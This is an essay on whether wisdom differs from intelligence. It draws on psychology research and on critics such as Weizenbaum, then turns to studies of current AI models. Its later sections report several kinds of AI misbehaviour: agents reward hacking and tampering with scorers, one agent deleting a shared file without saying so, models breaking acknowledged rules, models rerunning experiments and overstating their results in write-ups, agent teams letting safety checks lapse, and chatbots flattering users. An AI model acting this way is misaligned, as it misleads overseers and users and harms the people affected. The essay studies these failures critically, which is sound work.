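Trained raters mark each answer from 1 to 7 on every criterion, and an answer generally has to score above 5 on all of them to count as wise. One respondent to the marriage problem, whose answer scored low, said that marrying was a crazy idea and somebody should tell the girl so. Another, whose answer scored high, agreed that marrying at 15 is usually a bad thing, but wondered whether the girl was terminally ill, had just lost her parents or lived in a culture with different values. This respondent then considered how to talk to her and what she might be feeling.

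Intelligence helps only a little with these problems. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes gave three of them to 125 people in the Berlin area, along with many other tests (*The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, 1997). Wisdom scores correlated at 0.34 with vocabulary, 0.29 with abstract reasoning and 0.24 with practical knowledge, and had no significant correlation with mental speed. Together the intelligence tests explained 16% of the variation in wisdom scores. Most of this overlapped with personality and thinking style, and only about 2 percentage points were due to intelligence alone. The correlations in *How to measure wisdom* are weaker, at about 0.13 for vocabulary and 0.10 for reasoning.

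That second study also included a questionnaire about empathic concern, which is roughly how much sympathy people feel for others in trouble. Empathic concern had a correlation of −0.01 with the Berlin scores, so people who gave wiser answers didn't report caring more.

I think this is a weaker objection to Aristotle than it seems. Nearly everyone in such a study cares about other people to some extent, so the result suggests that extra sympathy doesn't improve the answers of people who already have some. It doesn't show how somebody with none would do. The result may also reveal a gap in the test. None of the five criteria covers what the speaker wants to happen to the girl, so a con man who understood teenagers could give an excellent answer. Baltes and Staudinger had assumed that good intentions went along with their criteria. By 2000 they were considering saying explicitly that people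 use wisdom for their own good and the good of others.

They also acknowledged having hardly any evidence about whether people who do well on the problems live well or behave wisely. The interview tests what people say about an imaginary person's life, which is closer to giving advice than to following it.

### Wise reasoning about conflicts

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, thinks of wisdom less as a body of knowledge than as a way of reasoning that people can use in one situation but fail to use in the next. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) describe his method in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*. People read about a conflict, for example in a letter to an advice column, and say how they think it will develop and why. Raters then check the answers for features such as considering everyone's point of view, expecting that things may change, admitting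 what one doesn't know and looking for a compromise.

*A route to well-being* (2013) reports that, in a random sample of Americans, those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, while intelligence was not associated with well-being. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* concludes that people with high general mental ability don't necessarily reason wisely.

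Wisdom and intelligence aren't independent, though. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, people who scored higher on the ability that comes from accumulated knowledge also reasoned more wisely, even after the researchers allowed for education and the length of the answers. People who hadn't gone to college scored about 1.4 standard deviations lower on that ability than people with postgraduate degrees. But when the researchers held ability constant, the less educated people reasoned more wisely about conflicts. This may be because people with less money depend more on getting along with relatives and neighbours, so they get more practice at handling conflicts.

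The measured overlap between wisdom and intelligence also depends on what the test emphasises. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* points out that tests of wisdom's cognitive side correlate more strongly with intelligence, while tests of its non-cognitive side correlate more strongly with things like values. It is therefore risky to treat any one correlation as the true measure of how much the two differ. In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers agreed on a common model, which Dong and colleagues summarise. It combines several ways of reasoning with moral aims, such as balancing one's own interests against other people's. Like Aristotle, these researchers hold that wisdom requires good ends as well as good thinking.

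### Clever people who reason badly

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, argued that intelligence tests leave out much of what it takes to think rationally, even setting aside whether a person's goals are good. One of his examples is a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

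The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her, and he is married. Most people say there is no way to know, because they haven't been told whether Anne is married. Very intelligent people can easily work out the answer when told to consider every possibility, but Stanovich reported that they are only slightly more likely than others to do it without being told.

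He and his colleague Richard West found something similar in people's opinions. They told American students about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other cars. The students were much more willing to ban the car from American roads when it was German than to let Germany ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on college entrance tests showed about as much of this bias as the others.

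Stanovich's explanation is that people taking an intelligence test know they have been given a problem and should do their best, while in life they first have to notice that their easy answer might be wrong. He thought noticing this depends on habits of mind that intelligence tests don't measure, such as a willingness to look for evidence against your own view.

The gap may be smaller than these examples suggest. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a broad test of rational thinking, and in 2016 they reported that its scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with mental ability. Clever people tend to make fewer reasoning errors across many kinds of problem, though they still make some.

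Most of these mistakes are also failures of cleverness in Aristotle's sense, because someone who gets the puzzle wrong has failed at what he was trying to do. Stanovich's work therefore helps with judgement, which includes noticing when to stop and think, but it is little help in deciding which ends are worth having, since a poisoner could do very well on his tests.

### Weizenbaum's judge

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to the subject through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. To his dismay, people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could eventually treat patients.

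In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that judgement isn't a kind of calculation. A calculation starts with something to maximise or a rule to follow, whereas we use judgement to choose between things that have no common measure, such as the old man's extra weeks of life and his wish to be at home. Weizenbaum thought people learn judgement by having bodies, being children and living among other people, and that they can't put everything they learn into words.

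John McCarthy once asked Weizenbaum in a debate what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and gave his own answer, "nothing". Weizenbaum thought it was obscene even to ask. He conceded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct verdict, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

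The argument about common measures is weaker than it looks. A doctor choosing a drug has to weigh survival against hearing, just as the treatment program does, even if she never writes down a rate for trading one against the other. Weizenbaum could reply that she has no fixed rate and works out what each is worth to the particular patient. That seems true, and it is a good objection to a table of three numbers, but not to every possible program.

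His other argument is about what we owe each other, so a better program wouldn't answer it. A man on trial may want his case heard by somebody who could have been in his place and who will take responsibility for the verdict. If so, a machine judge would wrong him even if its verdict were right, but the wrong wouldn't be that the verdict was unwise.

### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith accepted that neural networks, which nobody has to program with explicit rules, were very powerful. He called what they do "reckoning" and kept "judgement" for deliberation that is dispassionate but rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation.

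Smith thought the difference lies in how a system relates to the world. Every thinker works with representations, such as a medical record or a mental picture of a patient. A system that judges knows these can be wrong, and when they conflict with the world, it holds itself answerable to the world. Smith thought this requires commitment, so the system has to care whether it is right. He drew heavily on Haugeland, who thought scientists have to care when an experiment contradicts their theory.

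Suppose a clerk attaches the old man's name to the record of a forty-year-old woman with a kidney infection. The treatment program, which works only on the record, produces an excellent plan for the woman. A nurse stops as soon as she sees the man in the bed, because she was using the record to find out about him.

An engineer could add a check that compares the patient's age with a photograph. Smith could answer that the photograph is just another representation, which might also belong to somebody else, and that no list of checks is complete. But the nurse relies on representations too, including what she sees and remembers. Unlike the machine, she keeps looking when something seems odd, even if nobody told her to look for it.

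That ability is valuable, and a system without it will sometimes make terrible mistakes. But I doubt it settles the question about caring. If commitment to the world means reliably checking, admitting errors and looking for problems, a system might do all of this because its goals require it. If the system must also mind being wrong, Smith needs to show what that adds. He could fairly reply that he was describing an ideal for human thought, not predicting the error rates of machines. In that case, a machine could fall short of the ideal and still be right about the patient.

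### Learning judgement from examples

One could reply to both Weizenbaum and Smith that judgement is a skill, and that people learn skills from examples. A young doctor who sees a hundred frightened patients gradually learns to tell which of them want the truth straight away, though she may never be able to state the rule. A system that learns from enough cases might pick up the same skill without anyone stating the rule.

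Aristotle gives this reply some support. He advised people to listen to what the old and experienced say even when they can't prove it, because experience has "given them an eye". The Berlin research gives it more support. Staudinger and colleagues used sample answers to train each rater on a single criterion in about six hours, and the raters mostly agreed with one another. Untrained people who rated how wise the answers seemed produced similar results (r = 0.79). So people can recognise the pattern that makes an answer sound wise, and a machine might learn to recognise it too.

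Producing wise answers is harder. Clinical psychologists, who work on problems like these, did better than other professionals but averaged only 3.8 out of 7. Across four studies with 533 adults, Baltes and Staudinger found no rise in scores between the ages of about 25 and 75, so experience alone apparently doesn't make the average person wiser, at least by this measure. Perhaps people learn little from experience because the feedback is so poor. If a friend leaves her husband on your advice and is miserable, you never find out how she would have felt if she had stayed.

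A machine that learns from examples would have the same difficulty, and somebody would also have to decide which examples are good. If a hospital trains a program on thousands of past decisions that put too much weight on keeping people alive, the program will learn to do the same. It will be skilful and confident, but wrong about the old man. Aristotle would say that it had learned to hit a mark somebody else had chosen. Most people get their first ideas of what matters from their parents in much the same way, so learning judgement from others doesn't rule out having it. But a good learner needs a way to discover that its teachers were wrong.

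One of the Berlin experiments suggests how people do this. Before answering, some participants imagined discussing the problem with a person of their choice, and others discussed it with somebody they knew well. When people also had time to reflect, their scores rose by almost one standard deviation. The imaginary adviser is rather like Edelson's "model human", except that people used it to improve their own judgement instead of predicting someone else's feelings.

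### The indifferent adviser

Suppose the hospital employs a retired doctor to advise families on end-of-life decisions. When the old man's daughter asks which antibiotic is strongest, the adviser tells her to ask her father where he would like to be in three weeks. She gives advice like this for years, and it is always good. But she doesn't care at all what happens to the families, and wouldn't mind if the old man died in the hospital bed he wanted to leave. Is she wise?

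Her advice certainly is. If the daughter learned how the adviser felt, she might be hurt and go elsewhere for comfort, but she would have no reason to change her mind about what to ask her father. Indifference could even help, since the daughter's love for him may be why she can't stop thinking about antibiotics.

Aristotle's word for at least part of what the adviser has is "understanding". He distinguished it from practical wisdom, which "issues commands", whereas understanding "only judges" what someone else says about the same matters. A person of good understanding can assess a decision soundly without having to act on it.

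He would still have doubted that she could exist, because he thought that only a good person can see which ends are best and that wickedness distorts the view. This is plausible for wickedness, since a greedy man easily persuades himself that his father would be happier without expensive treatment. But indifference gives her no motive to deceive herself. She may have cared a great deal for thirty years and then burned out, without losing what she had learned about dying people. It is harder to say whether someone who had never cared about anyone could learn as much. Such a person would have to learn it from people who did care, but there are many of them and they have written a lot down.

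So correct beliefs about what matters and the skill to apply them seem to be enough for wise advice, but they aren't enough to make the adviser wise. Suppose the old man also has a son, who wants his inheritance and asks how to talk his father into refusing treatment. The adviser knows this would be wrong, but she also knows which of the father's fears would work best. Her beliefs don't stop her from telling the son, and this is why Aristotle thought a willing mistake counts against someone's wisdom. When we supposed that her advice is always good, we also supposed, without saying so, that she would refuse to help him.

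Something has to make her refuse. In most people it would be concern for the old man, but it could also be professional pride or a fixed habit of never helping anyone manipulate a patient. In a machine it could be a goal that nobody has reversed. Wisdom therefore requires both correct beliefs and that those beliefs govern what the adviser does, including when somebody asks for the opposite. In people this usually happens through caring, but I see no reason to think that is the only way.

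The adviser would lack one kind of wisdom. Psychologists distinguish general wisdom, or insight into life in general, from personal wisdom, or insight into one's own life. The Berlin problems test general wisdom. If the adviser is indifferent to the families but loves her garden, she can be wise about how to spend her Sundays. If she were indifferent to everything, it is hard to see what being wise about her own life would involve, since much of what makes a person's life go well depends on what that person cares about. This would be a terrible loss for a person, but an advisory program may have no life of its own to be wise about, and the old man's daughter isn't asking for advice about the program's life.

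## Capability and judgement in present machines

The indifferent adviser is imaginary, but researchers can now test real machines that solve extremely hard problems and may not care about anything.

Few people now doubt the competence of present machines. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves behave as they spread. The work also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn an infinitely thin needle around. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians had previously proved the Kakeya conjecture only up to three dimensions.

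In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described how it felt to read an earlier batch of these results, which included a problem he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. He wrote that he felt the importance of such questions "in my bones". The model found the answers, though nobody has shown that it cared about the questions.

Mathematics suits these machines because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it, which isn't true of most work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including two that had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

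### Cheating

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, so a model may learn to score highly without doing the task. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "reward hacking".

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents, models that can use software and act on their own, cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 software environments, and the testers ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, the user asked for more space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still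 using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates below come from the tracker and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate isn't negligible for an agent that works all day. If an agent meets 100 chances to cheat and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, independently of the others, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

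Ignorance can't explain many of the cases in which models cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that models which exploited bugs in METR's scoring code showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Ignorance may explain some other cases. The agent that deleted the file may not have known that anyone needed it, though a careful colleague would have asked.

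The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in tests of hacking skill. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the exercise or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It did not prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

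Training is a better explanation. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that a model rewarded in training for getting past a check may learn to satisfy the check and skip the work. The table fits this explanation, because two models from the same company can differ greatly.

The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability on CheatBench, 11%, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Grok had the highest, 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who also worked on the study of models' preferences, told IT Brew that an instruction as simple as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. This suggests that a cheating rate does not measure a fixed trait of the model.

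Training and caring can both explain the same behaviour, though. A child whose parents praise only her marks may learn to copy her homework. Her upbringing explains the copying, perhaps by explaining why she doesn't care about learning. If a model can come to care about anything, it presumably does so through training.

The cheating does show the kind of failure that mattered in the case of the indifferent adviser. A model that disavows cheating when asked, but cheats when it has the chance, has learned to state the right beliefs without reliably acting on them. Aristotle would have counted this more heavily against its wisdom than an honest mistake.

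### Overstated research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI on whether models can do original research. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for a new method of training language models and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised chips. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen that method or had access to the internet.

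On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method slowed training. Epoch put the figure at 15% after allowing for this and leaving out some gains that didn't count. Fable's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models recognised that the repetition would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

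Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The models described their methods in detail but left out that the methods did little or already existed. A person who cared a great deal about research, or at least about a research career, could do all of this. But John Haugeland thought a scientist has to mind when a result doesn't hold up, and the reruns are roughly what one would expect from a researcher who cared only about the score.

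Cheating can also make it hard to say how capable a model is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours they take skilled humans. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

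Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence would favour the larger figure, because it measures an agent by the reward it collects, even if the agent gets that reward by fooling the scorer. Preferring the smaller figure requires deciding what the task was for. So even measuring competence can require judgement, and in this case people had to supply it.

### Nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on a hospital task. The agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and at other times an agent acting as project manager divided it among eight others, all running on the same model.

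The agents had two goals they couldn't both meet. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be $1,445 a patient. To stay within the budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, so at least half of those with sepsis would go home untreated.

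Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's program caught a 59 percentage point smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and very small for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. It is therefore hard to predict how safely a model will behave in a team from how safely it behaves alone or how capable it is.

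Srinivasan and colleagues thought the cause might be diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less obliged to act when others could. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams with Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but argued that it didn't need fixing or left it to somebody else.

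They then tried several ways of organising the team. In one, the manager named a single agent as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work. In another, the manager first wrote a document setting out what safety required. The table compares these arrangements with an ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The last column shows how much of the improvement remains after controlling for whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

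| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Extra left after allowing for these steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

Most of the benefit of a safety lead seems to come from someone checking and repairing the whole program. The document hardly changes who checks, but probably makes each agent more cautious in its own part instead.

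The evidence for this mechanism isn't conclusive. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, but they only observed which teams did the checking, so something else about those teams might have mattered. On the news recommender, the same steps explained only 16% of the gap between teams and single agents. All the models were versions of Claude.

An agent that would have fixed the program when working alone let it pass when it had colleagues, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the agents didn't care about the patients. The idea of diffused responsibility comes from studies of people. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people who heard somebody having a seizure were less likely to get help if they thought others could hear it too. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset, so they don't seem to have been indifferent.

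The agents also had a defensible reason not to intervene. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can be dangerous too. These agents mostly needed someone to make the safety of the whole program part of one agent's job. Telling all eight that they were personally responsible for it didn't close the gap on the sepsis task, perhaps because each could still expect another to act.

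### The proposal for wise machines

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), including the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann, argue that capable machines do foolish things because they lack metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking.

One account of judgement starts from problems that calculation can't solve. The values at stake may have no common measure, for example, or nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about how things might turn out. But rules of thumb conflict. A doctor may know both "trust your judgement" and "trust the expert", and neither rule tells her which to follow in a given case. She needs metacognition to choose between them, to notice when she needs more information, and to stop herself when a rule that usually works is about to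 produce something absurd.

In their view this takes several habits, such as knowing the limits of one's knowledge, looking for other people's perspectives and noticing what is unusual about a case. The nurse who found the wrong man in the bed had this last habit. They suggest training machines in these habits instead of trying to give them the "right" values, since people disagree about values and today's may turn out to be mistaken.

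Some recent failures fit the diagnosis well. In one test, researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and $3,000 to investigate it. According to R&D World, one agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Another spent all its money in just over two days and couldn't use the roughly 100 hours it had left. Both could check their remaining time and money at any time. These are failures of Herbert Simon's stopping rules, which looked easy to program, and they have little to do with whether the agents cared.

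The cheating fits this explanation less well, because the models in Epoch's experiment monitored their own thinking at least well enough to recognise that the reruns would inflate their scores. Johnson and colleagues could reply that metacognition also includes controlling one's strategies, and that this control failed. That is true, but control has to serve some goal, and a con man could use the same habits to deceive people.

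Johnson and colleagues take some comfort from evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented towards the common good, and think wise machines might be too. I doubt this carries over to machines. The people in such studies already cared about others to some extent, so careful thinking may have helped them act on that concern. A machine might have no such concern to act on. Johnson and colleagues do list as an open question whether someone could turn a wise machine to malicious ends.

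They also proposed having several agents check one another's reasoning, as people do. Srinivasan and colleagues have since partly tested this idea. Reviews by dedicated reviewers, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably bring teams back to the standard of a single agent, and neither did reviews that focused on safety. Reviewers can miss the same problems, especially if they all run on the same model.

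### Good advice and flattery

Johnson and colleagues thought that tests of machine wisdom should score the reasoning as well as the answer. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test along these lines, *MoReBench*, with 1,000 moral scenarios. Each has a list of points that experts think a good answer should include or avoid. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict their scores on it. This is perhaps the most direct support for Barry Kort's remark that wisdom is a separate achievement from intelligence, though a model could learn to mention all the right considerations without giving them the right weight.

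Language models can do very well on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests about what people feel and how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. It has not been established that these models have feelings, and Edelson would not have been surprised that a machine could do this without them.

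People also like models' moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These ratings show that the advice sounded good to people who weren't involved. A person in the middle of a quarrel may prefer to hear that she is right. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) took posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave models the same conflict from each side. In 48% of cases the models told both people that they had done nothing wrong.

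Suppose the old man's daughter tells a chatbot that her father is giving up and she has to make him accept treatment. Later the old man tells it that his daughter won't listen to him. A flattering chatbot would support them both, and each would go back to the argument more certain. Each answer might sound kind and thoughtful by itself, so somebody would have to compare them to see the failure.

In a companion paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had participants discuss real conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot flattered them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

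This last result suggests that the flattery comes from training, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people rate flattery highly. In this respect flattery resembles cheating, since it can raise the user's rating without improving the answer. Johnson and colleagues had warned that an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and explained that it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

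These studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may flatter less. But the problem with the feedback remains. A user whose quarrel gets worse after a pleasant conversation with a model may never connect the two, and the developer sees only that she liked the answer.

### Conduct and concern

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than one run in a hundred. It may care about doing honest work, but a model would behave the same way if its training had simply penalised cheating, or if it recognised the scenarios as tests.

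Bad conduct is just as hard to interpret. A student who cheats in a medical exam may care desperately about becoming a doctor. A model that cheats may care about nothing, or it may care about its score, which would still be caring, even if a score is a poor thing to care about. Flattery is also ambiguous, since people often flatter those they love.

I think the evidence counts a little against the agents being concerned for the patients. Concern for somebody usually shows up in many situations, including ones where nobody has asked for it. The agents protected patients much better alone than with colleagues, which suggests that their good behaviour depended on how somebody had described the job. But the presence of other people also affected the bystanders in 1968, so this evidence is weak unless researchers can show that the agents are much more sensitive to who else is there than people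 are.

Which explanation is right would matter to a hospital in cases that nobody has tested. We trust a good nurse in an emergency she has never seen partly because we know she wants the patient to live, and we expect her to work out what to do. We have less reason to expect this of an agent that has only learned not to cheat in situations like those in its training. A large and varied set of tests can partly make up for this, but the hospital would still have to find out how the agent behaves in each new arrangement, even one as ordinary as working with eight colleagues.
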